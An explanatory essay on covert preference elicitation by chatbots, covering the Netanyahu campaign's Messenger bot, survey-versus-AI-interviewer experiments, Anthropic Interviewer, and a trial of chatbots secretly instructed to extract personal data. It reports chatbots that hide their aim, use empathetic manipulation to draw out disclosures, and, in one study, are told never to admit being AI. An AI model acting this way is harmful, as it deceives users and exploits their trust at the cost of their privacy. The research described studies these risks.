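# How Chatbots Gather Users' Opinions and Values Without Asking

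## What it means for a chatbot to gather preferences without asking

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people, in writing or aloud. People talk to chatbots for company, amusement and help, and along the way they mention what they like, believe and worry about. Whoever runs the chatbot can keep these conversations, study them, and use them to train the next version. Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people want, whether by asking them or by observing them. It is covert when the person does not recognise it while it is happening, even if a policy document mentions it.

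### The Netanyahu campaign's chatbot

One well-documented case predates the current kind of AI. On 25 January 2019, the election campaign of Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister and leader of the Likud party, launched a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. It ran through both of that year's elections, in April and September, and Israelis called it the Bibi-bot. Its scripted messages were written in the first person under Netanyahu's name, and users answered mostly by pressing buttons. Ben-David and Carmi (2025), in *Dark Cycles*, followed it from the first day with two research accounts. They used one to press only the buttons that favoured Netanyahu and the other to try different paths, and documented 48 conversations that the bot began.

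People reached the bot through advertisements. In March 2019 Netanyahu's page ran 67 versions of an ad that asked readers which issues mattered most in the election and invited them to tell him privately. But when the researchers wrote to the bot unprompted, they got a stock reply promising to be in touch soon. The campaign placed its own questions between videos and games. It typically opened with "may I ask you a small question?" and then asked about the user's past or next vote. Ben-David, a communication scholar at the Open University of Israel, quotes one such question in her account of the affair: "Would you vote for me and the Likud in the upcoming election?" Users could click a button for yes, no or "I am still unsure".

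Other messages were questions in form only. On 16 March, users read "would you vote for a candidate supported by Iran?" and could choose between "No way", "Never" and "Are you nuts?". From any of these replies, the campaign could learn that someone was there and responding, but nothing about that person's vote.

The campaign kept the answers to the real questions, as Topaz Luk, Netanyahu's new media adviser, confirmed in an interview between the two elections. He said this was "all according to Facebook's rules" and likened the bot to a polling system. The messages sent to the two research accounts support what he said. Both accounts received identical messages for weeks, but shortly before each election the campaign turned the bot into a call centre and wrote only to the account that had declared for Netanyahu. According to Ben-David, on election day in September it also wrote to users it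 had earlier left alone. Supporters received a script and a stranger's telephone number, made the call, and pressed a button to report whether the stranger was for, against or undecided. In July the bot had also asked for personal data about friends and relatives who backed Likud. The campaign was therefore collecting the political views of people who had never opened the chat.

It is less certain what else the bot stored. Ben-David and Carmi think it likely that the campaign received users' profile data as soon as they started a chat, since Messenger gave developers access to such data and the bot addressed users in the correct grammatical gender in Hebrew. In September 2019 the newspaper The Marker revealed an unsecured Likud database that sorted a million citizens into supporters, objectors and undecided. The bot used nearly the same categories, but Ben-David says no evidence connects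 it to the database.

The best available evidence of what users knew is Ben-David's impression that many of the less technical ones believed they were chatting with the prime minister himself. Nobody measured this. Ben-David and Carmi (2024) also acknowledge, in the accepted manuscript of *Dark Cycles*, that they could not see the bot's inner workings or estimate how many people used it. Ben-David had also joined a petition against the bot to Israel's Central Elections Committee. Her involvement is a reason to treat her impression of what users believed as a guess, but it does not weaken the evidence from the screenshots or Luk's admission.

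Facebook never suspended the bot over the voting question. In March 2019, an Israeli television channel reported that Facebook had demanded an end to the data collection. *Netanyahu Data Collection Chatbot Irks Facebook* (Pick, 2019) reports that a Facebook spokeswoman confirmed only that the company was in talks with Likud, and said that using bots broke no policy. Facebook suspended the bot that September for hate speech and for misusing the period in which bots may contact people. It suspended the bot again on election day for publishing poll results during the legal blackout, but restored it within a few hours, according to Reuters' *Facebook briefly blocks Netanyahu chatbot on election day* (2019). In January 2021, Facebook suspended the bot for a week on privacy grounds. Ynet News' *Facebook deletes Netanyahu post, suspends chatbot over privacy violation* reports that the bot had been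 asking followers for the details of people over 60 who had not had a coronavirus vaccine, and that Facebook objected to the request for medical information.

### What a chat about a film leaves behind

The Bibi-bot put its questions into words, but most chatbots don't need to. For example, an invented user named Marta opens a general-purpose chatbot at 11:40 on a Tuesday night. She writes that she has just finished a late shift and wants a film with no police in it. The chatbot suggests a courtroom drama. Marta presses the button for a different answer and gets a comedy about two sisters who take over a failing bakery. She writes that it sounds good and that her own sister would never have stuck it out. They chat about sisters for ten minutes, and she gives the last reply a thumbs-up. The next evening she returns to say that the film was sweet but the landlord got off far too lightly.

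The stored record of all this is the interaction log. From this one chat a company could record:

- Marta's words, including the late shift, the sister and the verdict on the landlord;
- the chatbot's words, including both proposals and whatever it wrote just before she brought up her family;
- the time, the length of each session, the device, a rough location, and the account with anything else attached to it;
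- her behaviour: the request for a different answer, the thumbs-up, the ten minutes, the return on Wednesday;
- labels that software adds afterwards, such as "works shifts", "close to family", "dislikes the police" or "sides with tenants".

The labels are guesses, unlike everything above them in the list. "Dislikes the police" could easily be wrong. Marta may be married to a police officer and hear enough about police work at home.

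Four words that people often use interchangeably have different meanings here. A *sentiment* is a feeling for or against something at a given moment, and "sweet" expresses one. An *opinion* is a judgement about how things are or ought to be, such as that the landlord deserved worse. A *preference* ranks one option over another, as when Marta would rather have the bakery than the courtroom. *Values* are broad, fairly stable aims that guide a person's choices across situations, such as fairness or loyalty to family. The log contains no values, so an analyst has to infer them from many sentiments, opinions and preferences, and each step adds room for error.

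A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked, while a *revealed preference* is what their choices or reactions are taken to show they want. A Likud voter who pressed "Sure thing!" stated a preference. When the same voter asked for a fifth telephone number late in the evening, they revealed something about how strongly they held it. Marta volunteered "nothing with police" as part of a request, which is close to a stated preference. Her rejection of the courtroom drama seems to be a revealed one, though she may just have seen the film already. Economists like revealed preferences because choosing means giving something up, whereas saying what you want does not. But what a choice reveals depends on the alternatives offered and what the chooser knew about them. The question about Iran is an extreme example, because every button meant no, so pressing one revealed no preference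 between candidates.

Much of what chatbot companies collect is *implicit feedback*, meaning behaviour they interpret as approval or disapproval without asking the user for a judgement. Marta's ten minutes on sisters and her return on Wednesday would both count. The thumbs-up would not, because the company uses that button to ask users for a judgement, though only about a single reply.

### What a survey settles beforehand

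Before the first interview, the designers of a consented survey have to define the population they want to describe, draw a sample from it by a known method so that they can estimate how far the sample might differ from that population, and fix the wording of each question. They also have to tell people that they are being studied, by whom and for what purpose, and give them a way to refuse.

A chat log covers only people who chose to use the product. The Bibi-bot's users were even less representative, because the campaign had aimed its ads at particular audiences by inferred political leaning. If 70 per cent of them had pressed the Likud button, one could have concluded almost nothing about Israeli voters in general. Luk's comparison with a polling system is misleading here, because a pollster wants to know about the electorate and can discard the names once the answers are in, while the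 campaign wanted to know whom to call and had no use for an answer without an identity attached.

The bot does rather well on wording because it gave both research accounts the same questions. Marta's chatbot fails completely on this point, since it never asked her about landlords. She brought them up because of a film the chatbot had picked, and another user with the same views who watched a different film would have left no record of them. This makes a missing opinion in a log very hard to interpret. In a survey, "no answer" means that somebody heard the question and declined to answer, but in a log it usually means that the subject never came up. One advantage is that Marta was not trying to please an interviewer, and her remark about the landlord was her own. But unprompted remarks from people who were not selected as a sample do not measure public opinion.

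The campaign chatbot differs most from a survey in its purpose. Its users could see that they were answering a political question, but not that the answer would decide whether the campaign later recruited them to telephone strangers. Similar doubts about purpose arose in Israel's 2026 campaign. When Netanyahu published what he called his personal phone number that August, a political correspondent suspected a scheme to harvest voters' numbers, according to JTA's *‘Have a problem, call the PM,’ says Netanyahu* (2026). In the same week, Tausig (2026) wrote about a new Netanyahu bot in *דברו איתי* ("Talk to Me"), asking whether people can consent at all to giving information when they cannot see why it is being collected.

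Refusal is the subtlest of the five. Bibi-bot users could ignore a message or press "I am still unsure", but they could not answer the prime minister and decline to have their answer stored in the database, because nobody presented these as separate choices. Marta is in the same position, except that she has not noticed there is anything to decline.

### Three degrees of covertness

"Covert" can describe many different practices, and it helps to ask what a careful person could have learned about them by reading everything available.

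Sometimes people don't know that their opinions are being collected at all. The clearest example is the strangers whom volunteers called for the Bibi-bot. They knew a volunteer was calling, but in the scripts that Ben-David and Carmi reproduce, the volunteer never tells them that he or she will then press a button classifying them as supporter, opponent or undecided. The bot's own users could see the question they were being asked, but not that their answers were stored or how they were used, and the first-person messages misled them about who was listening.

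In other cases, a user who reads the notice carefully learns that the company stores chats but not what it infers from them. Suppose Marta's chatbot carries a notice that it keeps conversations "to improve the service", and the company then infers her likely politics from remarks about landlords and police that she made while discussing a film. She agreed to the storage of that chat but had no way of knowing that it would reveal her politics. Language models make such inference much easier than scripts did. In June 2026, after reports that Likud planned an AI chatbot, Ben-David argued in The Seventh Eye, an Israeli media-watch site, that such systems can infer fears, identities and party loyalty from patterns of conversation even when the user never states them. She was describing a capability and a risk, not a documented case of a party doing this. Still, opportunities for such inference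 are growing. Йак (2026) reported in *«Бот-Гвир»* ("Bot-Gvir") that Itamar Ben-Gvir's party presented an AI tool on WhatsApp in October 2026 that invites citizens' questions, ideas and criticism.

A chatbot's terms can disclose everything, including inference, and still hardly anyone notices. In March, Marta pressed "Accept" on terms that disclosed, in paragraph nine, that the company infers users' interests and values from their conversations and trains its models on those inferences.

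Arguably, this last case should not be called covert, because the company concealed nothing. If unread terms made a practice covert, most mortgages would be covert too, and the word would no longer distinguish people who really do hide things. Research on manipulative interface design gives this view some support. In the scheme that Ben-David and Carmi borrow from it, "covert" means hiding the mechanism of influence, while obscuring or delaying information that people need is a separate fault called "information hiding". Paragraph nine looks like information hiding, if it is a fault at all.

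This seems right about blame, since a company that publishes its practices has behaved better than one that hides them, and a critic who uses one word for both is being unfair. (Whether an unread notice amounts to legal consent is a separate matter.) But the opening definition of covert elicitation depends on what the person recognises at the time, which is what matters for judging the data. Marta talks about landlords in the same way whether or not paragraph nine exists. She is not answering a question about her values, so she has not weighed her words as she might if asked, and she has had no occasion to refuse. Unread disclosure therefore belongs under the broad term "covert elicitation" when judging what can be inferred from a log, but it needs its own name when assigning blame.

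### From approval to training, and who can check

Companies also use records of what people like to shape the chatbot itself. They first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but doesn't train it to behave in any particular way. Then they collect human judgements, typically by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores an answer to a request by predicting how much people would approve of it. In the standard version, if answer A scores higher than answer B by a gap of d, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A gap of zero gives 50 per cent and a gap of 2 gives about 88. The company then adjusts the chatbot, over many rounds, so that its answers earn higher scores. The chatbot therefore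 learns from predicted approval, and the accuracy of the predictions depends on the quality of the judgements behind them. Those judgements can come from paid raters or from the reactions of ordinary users, as with Meta's character chatbots.

This is why oversight of user values has two levels. The first is users' power to see, correct or refuse the record of their own values, which Marta would use to find and delete the label "dislikes the police". The second is the power of outsiders, such as researchers, regulators and journalists, to check which values a model has learned and from whom. Having one of these powers does not provide the other. If Marta deletes her label today, that does not change a reward model that has already trained on her chats, and an auditor who establishes that a model favours tenants over landlords has not told Marta what the company has recorded about her.

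Ben-David could not find out where Likud kept its data in 2019 or whether the people whose data it held knew about it. Outsiders had only screenshots from a handful of accounts, because Facebook had shut down the browser add-ons that researchers used to monitor targeted messages, and its public Ad Library disclosed nothing about targeting through Messenger. These screenshots were enough to document what a scripted bot sent, since a script sends much the same thing to everyone. The same two research accounts would reveal far less about a chatbot that composes a new reply for each user.

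## What people tell a form, an AI interviewer and a friendly chatbot

Suppose a tenants' charity wants to know what people like Marta think of landlords. It could put the question on a web form. It could have an AI interviewer tell her who wants to know and why, then ask the question and follow up on her answers. Or it could run a friendly chatbot that talks about films and keeps steering the conversation towards rent. It isn't obvious which would get her to say the most, or to answer most honestly. Researchers have compared forms with AI interviewers several times. Chatbots that hide their purpose are harder to study, because experimenters normally have to tell people what they are agreeing to, but one randomised trial came close to testing one.

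### AI interviewers against web surveys

Open questions, which people answer in their own words, have always worked poorly in web surveys. Respondents get tired of typing, and many skip the question or write "N/A". A human interviewer can ask what they meant, but hiring one is expensive.

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared a chatbot with an ordinary web survey. About 600 gamers gave a market research firm their opinions of two new game trailers. Half of them took the survey, and the other half talked to a chatbot that asked open questions and followed up when answers lacked detail. The researchers scored more than 5,200 free-text answers on how informative, relevant, specific and clear they were, criteria from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. The chatbot's users gave better answers on these measures and were more engaged.

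The study predates chatbots built on large language models, so it is now mostly of historical interest. It compared a chatbot with a form as a whole, so we can't tell whether the follow-ups, the small talk or the novelty made the difference. Four of its seven authors worked for Juji, a company that makes chatbots. None of the criteria measures honesty, since someone who found a trailer dull could still write a clear, specific and relevant paragraph praising it.

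Later experiments tested the AI interviewer's techniques separately. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,800 Americans from an online panel in July 2024, after a consent notice saying they might be talking to an AI. The questions covered the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and the respondent's job. One group got no follow-ups. In another, the chatbot asked people to say more or to clarify. In the third, it sorted each answer into a category on the spot and asked the respondent to confirm the category.

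Asking people to say more made their answers about national problems and the economy more specific and better explained. It also lengthened the average survey from three minutes to six and made people two or three percentage points more likely to drop out at the first question. Those who stayed rated the experience slightly worse. The follow-up answers scored no higher than the first ones on a measure of originality, meaning how far a person's wording departs from everyone else's.

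We learn more about honesty from the group that confirmed categories. In the version published in 2026, Barari and colleagues compare these respondents' confirmations with the judgements of three human coders, who read a sample of the same kinds of answers. Respondents confirmed 96 per cent of the categories the chatbot proposed for their reasons for feeling good or bad about the economy, while the coders agreed with 67 per cent. For news sources, the figures were 93 and 61 per cent. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5 per cent of the time, but the coders thought it applied to between 10 and 40 per cent of answers, depending on the question.

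Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes because it is easier or more polite than saying no. Some of the gap could come from coders' errors, since respondents presumably know what they meant better than a stranger does. But a user's "yes, exactly" may not confirm that a chatbot has summed up their opinion correctly. Marta might well agree that she sides with tenants just because a chatbot suggested it nicely.

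In a preliminary draft, *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI interview changes people's answers. In December 2024, they recruited 2,243 Americans and asked for their views on letting undocumented immigrants stay legally under certain conditions and on raising tariffs. One group only marked their views on a seven-point scale. A second marked the scale and then answered a fixed question about why they held those views. A third marked the scale before talking to an AI interviewer, a fourth marked it afterward, and a fifth had only the interview.

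People gave the AI interviewer more than twice as many words as they gave the fixed question, and on average 0.75 more reasons for their view on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. The median time rose from under seven minutes to as much as fourteen and a half for the same three dollars in pay, but satisfaction fell by only about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, which may well not be a real difference.

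But people who talked to the AI before marking the scale were about a third of a point more favourable to letting immigrants stay, with no comparable shift on tariffs. Austin and colleagues also asked everyone who had marked the scale to mark it again later in the survey. Those who had talked to the AI in between were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer on immigration than those who had no follow-up, and 8 points more likely on tariffs. On average they moved towards the extremes, but only by 0.064 on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs, on a measure that could run from −3 to 3. People asked the fixed "why" question moved outwards by similar amounts, although those estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect. So having to give reasons may be enough to cause this movement, whether or not an AI asks for them.

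Austin and colleagues say researchers have no clear way to tell which answer is the real one. The considered answer may be closer to a person's values and the quick one closer to how they will react to a headline, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is true.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what researchers hope to gain from this. In autumn 2025, an AI interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, by voice or text, and they then answered all the migration questions from a major German election survey. People with similar survey scores often understood the subject quite differently. The paper describes three hypothetical respondents who all want less immigration and would get the same score on a form. One is thinking mainly of housing shortages in her city, where she recently had trouble finding a flat. Another is fond of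 his immigrant colleagues and has come up with his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third is repeating what her family says and has little to add when pressed.

People who finished the interview rated it at least as highly as the survey, though the share who finished depended on whether they spoke, typed or had a choice. Wuttke and colleagues also found that changing the model behind an AI interviewer can change the questions people are asked, a problem that forms don't have. When they tried replacing GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind their text interviewer, with the newer GPT-5, the new model asked too many follow-up questions and the interviews ran too long, so they went back to GPT-4o.

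### Anthropic Interviewer

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has used this method on a far larger scale. Anthropic (2025) describes its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, as a version of Claude with instructions for conducting interviews. Researchers give it a research goal and some hypotheses. It drafts questions and a conversation plan, which the researchers edit. It talks to each person for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adapting to their answers. Afterwards, a researcher works through the transcripts with the AI's help, and a separate AI tool groups the themes and counts how many people raised each one.

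The first trial covered 1,250 workers: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworking platforms, where people do small online tasks for money, and all of them agreed to let the company analyse and publish their transcripts. In the general group, 86 per cent said AI saved them time, 69 per cent brought up the stigma of using it at work, and 55 per cent expressed anxiety about what it would do to their future. One fact-checker, who had kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, told the AI interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process". The fact-checker might have been as open with a human interviewer they didn't know.

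In the interviews, 65 per cent of professionals said AI mainly worked alongside them, and 35 per cent said it mainly did tasks for them. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations found 47 per cent for the first kind of use and 49 per cent for the second. Anthropic suggests that the two groups may differ, that people may rework what Claude gives them after the chat ends, or that they may see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. The interview figures also count people, while the conversation figures count tasks, so the gap is weak evidence that people described their use of AI inaccurately.

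Of the participants, 97.6 per cent rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, and 99 per cent said they would recommend the format. Crowdworkers have some reason to please whoever is hiring them, so these figures probably overstate their satisfaction.

For a week in December 2025, Anthropic used a pop-up in Claude to invite people with ordinary accounts at least two weeks old to an interview about AI, and 80,508 of them took part, in 159 countries and 70 languages. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, everyone got the same core questions, including what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether it had ever taken a step towards that, and what worried them. The follow-up questions varied with the answers. Claude then labelled each transcript with the person's main wish and every concern they had raised.

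The largest group, 18.8 per cent, wanted AI to help them do better work. Another 13.7 per cent wanted personal growth or better wellbeing, and 13.5 per cent wanted help running their lives. When asked, 81 per cent said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (26.7 per cent), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9).

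The follow-ups seem to have affected what people said they wanted. Many started with productivity, then talked about their families when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. An office worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. These people had moved from a preference to something closer to a value, which a form tends to miss. But the question may also have helped to produce the value. Someone who wants to get through email faster, when asked about the deeper hope behind it, will probably think of something that reflects well on them, such as time with family. Without a comparison group that got no such follow-ups, it's hard to say how much of this the interviewer uncovered and how much it prompted.

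Anthropic acknowledges that its respondents were active users who already found Claude worthwhile, and that asking about hopes before fears may have kept their answers positive. Claude also both asked people for their opinions of AI and coded their answers, which raises doubts similar to those about a car company's interviewer doing the same with car owners' opinions of cars.

The project handles consent much better than the Bibi-bot. People knew they were in an interview, knew who was running it and could ignore the pop-up. Anthropic told them beforehand that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. Anthropic also says in its notice for these sessions that it uses the responses to improve its models and services.

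Even so, not all of the resulting data came from questions. For a separate report on the economic side of the interviews, Anthropic had Claude infer people's occupations from details they mentioned in passing, and judge from their remarks whether they felt their own job was at risk. These people had agreed to the interview, but some of the labels attached to them describe things nobody had asked about. (For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may also combine answers with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude.)

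### A chatbot that hides its aim

All of those respondents knew roughly what the interviewer was after. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built chatbots with hidden instructions to collect personal data, but told participants only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. Participants could talk about anything they liked. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let anyone withdraw their data.

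The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and offered them four dollars for about 20 minutes. After they removed people who had failed attention checks, barely chatted or given the same answer to everything, 502 remained. They had randomly assigned each person to one of twelve chatbots, which combined four styles of conversation with three language models: a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3, and a small model from the French company Mistral.

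In the ordinary style, the chatbot simply chatted. In the direct style, it openly asked for personal details throughout. In the helpful style, it answered the user's question first and then asked for details. In the sympathetic style, which Zhan and colleagues call "reciprocal", it did the same but also responded with empathy and reassurance, avoided judging, and told short stories about other people's experiences. Software then searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from names and ages to health and income. A researcher who coded 60 of the conversations by hand largely agreed with the software's results.

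| Style | Personal data collected | How users saw it | People with verified false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Trusted, rarely asked for data | 3 |
| Direct | Most | Risky, asked for too much | 16 |
| Helpful | About as much as the direct style | Risky, asked for too much | 17 |
| Sympathetic | Less than direct or helpful, more than ordinary | Trusted about as much as the ordinary style | 4 |

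The three data-collecting chatbots asked for personal data about equally often, so the sympathetic one doesn't seem to have collected less because it asked less. None of its users reported discomfort, whereas users objected to the questions in a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the helpful one. One user said of the direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated". A person who wanted advice on changing jobs complained that the helpful chatbot asked for a name and age when it should have asked about skills.

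The choice of model mattered less. The large Llama collected the most data, and users noticed its many requests, often for several things at once, but didn't consider it riskier than the small models. The Mistral model collected the least, mainly because it tended to stop following its instructions after the first few exchanges and just answer questions.

Zhan and colleagues also tried a form. They told 50 new participants that they could give some personal details in return for a more personalised chat, or continue without giving any. Only 12 (24 per cent) gave any details, while 39 of the 40 people who talked to the helpful chatbot on the large Llama disclosed something, as did 40 of the 43 who talked to the sympathetic one.

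This is a large difference, but it isn't a clean comparison of forms with conversations. The researchers recruited the form group separately instead of assigning it at random, and compared it only with versions of the chatbot that had been especially good at collecting data. The form also let people refuse with one button, while the chatbots kept asking. A compulsory form would have done better than 24 per cent, and a chatbot that asked once and offered a "no thanks" button would surely have done worse than 90.

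The difference in depth is more convincing. Three people wrote something in the form's open box, and one of them wrote only "I like country music". A person who asked the sympathetic chatbot for honeymoon advice ended up explaining that the couple had met at 16, that the family would come along on the honeymoon, and that the mother still opposed the marriage but would not decide the matter. No demographic form would collect these details, and we can learn a good deal from them about how that person weighs family against independence.

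### Who got lied to

After the chat, Zhan and colleagues asked participants whether they had given false information. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, users of the direct or helpful one were significantly more likely to say they had, while users of the sympathetic one were about equally likely.

To check whether participants had accurately reported giving true or false information, the researchers compared what some of them had said in the chat with their Prolific records, such as age, gender and country of residence. They sampled 70 people who admitted to giving false information and could check 41 of them. Forty had done so, and the last column of the table shows which chatbots they had been talking to. The researchers also sampled 70 people who said they had been truthful and could check 20 of them, of whom 17 matched the records.

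The open requests brought in the most data and most of the confirmed lies. The sympathetic chatbot brought in less data but seemed harmless, and its users rarely said they had lied to it. If the trial is right, people who notice they are being questioned may give false answers to protect themselves, while those who feel listened to may tell the truth. This challenges the usual assumption behind consented surveys, that telling respondents what is going on improves the data as well as being polite. It would also give a company that cared only about accuracy a reason to keep its users from noticing that they are being questioned.

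The count of liars is limited evidence of how honest each chatbot's users were, because the researchers could catch a lie only when someone had stated a detail that was on file, and people stated far more such details to the direct and helpful chatbots. The ordinary chatbot collected almost nothing that could be checked, so its three confirmed liars don't show how honest its users were. The figures also don't give a rate of lying per answer for any style. The case for the sympathetic chatbot therefore rests mainly on what its users said about their own honesty. Those reports were mostly reliable, but 3 of the 20 people who claimed to have been truthful and could be checked had given details that didn't match. Out-of-date records might explain one or two of the mismatches, and people who enjoyed a chat may also be reluctant to think they lied in it.

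Some people gave openly false answers as a way of refusing, because the conversation gave them no simple way to refuse. One participant wrote "My name is Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)", and another asked the chatbot to call them Anonymous. Software that extracts names from chat logs will record Josh as a real name. The form had a button that let people skip all of it, and 38 out of 50 did. Four of the 12 who gave details still gave false ones, including all three who filled in every field, so an easy way to refuse doesn't stop people lying, though it probably means that fewer of them need to.

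The trial also can't separate the effect of "awareness" from the effect of being asked sensible questions. Users of the direct and helpful chatbots noticed the questions more, but they also found them less relevant and less justified, whereas the sympathetic chatbot asked about whatever the person had just brought up. No chatbot in the trial asked relevant questions and also said openly what they were for. Some of the evidence suggests that being asked sensible questions mattered more than not noticing them. One user of the sympathetic chatbot answered despite noticing that it was asking for personal information, and said it was polite and kind about it, "so I didn't really mind".

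If the result was due to relevance, it is much less worrying for consented research, because an AI interviewer can explain itself and still ask good questions. But the experiments on AI interviewing don't confirm this, because they measured how much people said and how they felt about it but didn't check their answers against any outside record.

The participants were also unusual. Each had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific with an approval rate of 98 per cent or more, and each knew that a university was running the study. They may have trusted the chatbot because they trusted the researchers, or played along because they were being paid. Zhan and colleagues reply that many people lied about details Prolific already held, which suggests they reacted to the chatbot much as they would outside a study. This is fair evidence about the people who lied, but weaker evidence about those who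 confided in a chatbot for 20 minutes and never used it again, and it is no evidence about what happens over months of use.

For anyone interested in values, the trial's most serious gap is that it measured personal facts. Someone's age is on record, and a person who gives the wrong one knows it, but there is no record of what Marta really thinks of landlords, and she may misstate it without noticing. With opinions, lying is probably a smaller danger than agreeing with a friendly partner who seems to expect a certain answer. A sympathetic chatbot that validates whatever a person feels could easily cause this, and the respondents who said yes to 96 per cent of a survey chatbot's categories suggest that people need little encouragement. The low rate of lying is therefore much weaker evidence for the accuracy of opinions gathered this way than for the accuracy of names and ages.

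### Whether people are franker with machines

People tend to give answers that make them look good, especially when another person is asking. This social desirability bias is why surveys overstate voting and understate heavy drinking. A machine might reduce it, since respondents have nobody to impress.

In a 2015 experiment reported in *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, human and automated interviewers questioned people by voice or text on 15 topics where some answers are embarrassing, such as drinking, smoking and sexual partners. People admitted to more undesirable behaviour when the interviewer was automated, and also when they were texting instead of speaking. The effects varied widely by question. People were more likely to admit to frequent drinking and not attending religious services when the interviewer was automated, while texting led them to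 disclose more about cigarettes and sexual partners.

People often say they open up to AI because they don't feel judged. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people interviewed by an AI said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or evaluating them. Participants in a health study, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), told a diary chatbot about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative, and one said they wouldn't want to bother friends with such things. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that most respondents were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI caller as with a human one, though only six people in one survey round and none in the other preferred the AI. These findings come from small groups describing their own feelings, and people who feel free to share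 don't necessarily tell the truth.

Other results show no effect, or the opposite one. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, a 2026 experiment with about 370 people, compared a chatbot, a human typing through a computer and a human in the room. In the basic comparison, health disclosure didn't differ significantly between them, though the average was highest with the human in the room. Most people who were typing to a human seem to have thought they were talking to a machine. They scored 5.1 out of 7 on a question about this, against 5.9 for those who really had the chatbot, so the study is weak evidence about the difference between those two groups. The comparison with the human in the room is sounder, and it doesn't support the idea that people disclose more to chatbots.

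*Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* (2022) found nearly identical scores on a social desirability scale across all five ways of interviewing people online. But the study compared communication media, and its scale measures a general tendency to present oneself favourably, so it might not detect someone under-reporting how much they drink.

People can also be polite to machines. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave an artificial agent overly positive opinions. They also cite a 2018 study by Sannon and others in which people were less willing to share sensitive matters, such as financial stress, with a chatbot that had a human-like personality. The success of Zhan and colleagues' sympathetic chatbot may be consistent with this, because the few people who disliked that chatbot mostly objected to its attempts to seem human, such as its stories about other people's experiences,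 and nobody complained about its support. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), which draws on a large survey from 2025, likewise found that the people who confided most deeply were those who saw AI as clearly non-human but felt that it was similar to them in structure. That is only a correlation, and the study's measure of depth was rather unreliable.

The case that people admit more to machines than to human interviewers is reasonable for embarrassing behaviour and weak for most other things. This effect also gives a chatbot little advantage over a web form, which has no human listening either. People may also want to look good to the chatbot itself. Anthropic notes that its respondents knew an AI was interviewing them about their use of AI, which could have changed what they said. People who would tell a machine about their drinking might still be reluctant to criticise Claude when Claude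 is the interviewer.

People may also share more with a chatbot over time without realising it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked to language models over repeated sessions and described their conversations as gradually deeper and more intimate, though the change was small. Participants whose model remembered earlier conversations rated their own openness no higher than the others did, but a count of the personal details in their messages suggests they may have disclosed more. Personalising the model with a survey may have increased people's regret about what they had shared, while personalising it from memory made it seem less creepy.

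## Inferring one person's values from casual conversation

Marta has never told her chatbot what she values, so anyone who wants to know how much fairness matters to her has to infer it from her remarks, such as one about a landlord. A language model can now attempt this for every user at little cost. To check whether its inferences are accurate, researchers need both the chats and a separate measure of the same people's values, and few studies have both.

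### A month with Day

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Participants signed consent forms first and received about $84 each. On average, they sent 159 messages over eight or nine sessions and chatted for 3.3 hours, although the study required only 40 minutes. They talked about rodeos, exams, video games, dinner and their friends' troubles.

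Yun and colleagues instructed the chatbot Day to act as a curious friend who had a body, got bored and never admitted to being an AI. They told Day to bring up new topics to learn more about the user, but its basic instructions didn't mention values. They wanted values to come up in ordinary talk about people's days, not in answers to questions about them.

Another part of the system did look for values, though. At the start of each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read everything the user had written so far and drew up a plan for Day. For some plans, the researchers asked Gemini to work out the person's "core motivations, fears, values". For others, they asked it to find parts of the person's life that Day hadn't heard about yet. Day then received a profile of the user and a list of goals for the conversation. Some chats that may have felt aimless to participants therefore followed a plan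 based on a guess at their values, so the study may overstate how much a chatbot would learn from small talk alone.

### From messages to a value profile

Yun and colleagues processed each log in two ways. The first produced a map of topics. Software split the log into short windows (four messages according to the main text, 20 to 30 exchanges according to an appendix), and Gemini identified the main topics in each, such as "public napping" or "cheap chicken recipes". The software merged topics with nearly the same meaning. Gemini then placed each topic under one or more of six headings (people, lifestyle, education, work, culture and leisure), scored the person's feelings about it from −7 to +7, and wrote a short explanation with links to the supporting messages. From Marta's chat, this might produce "landlords getting off lightly", filed under culture with a score of −4.

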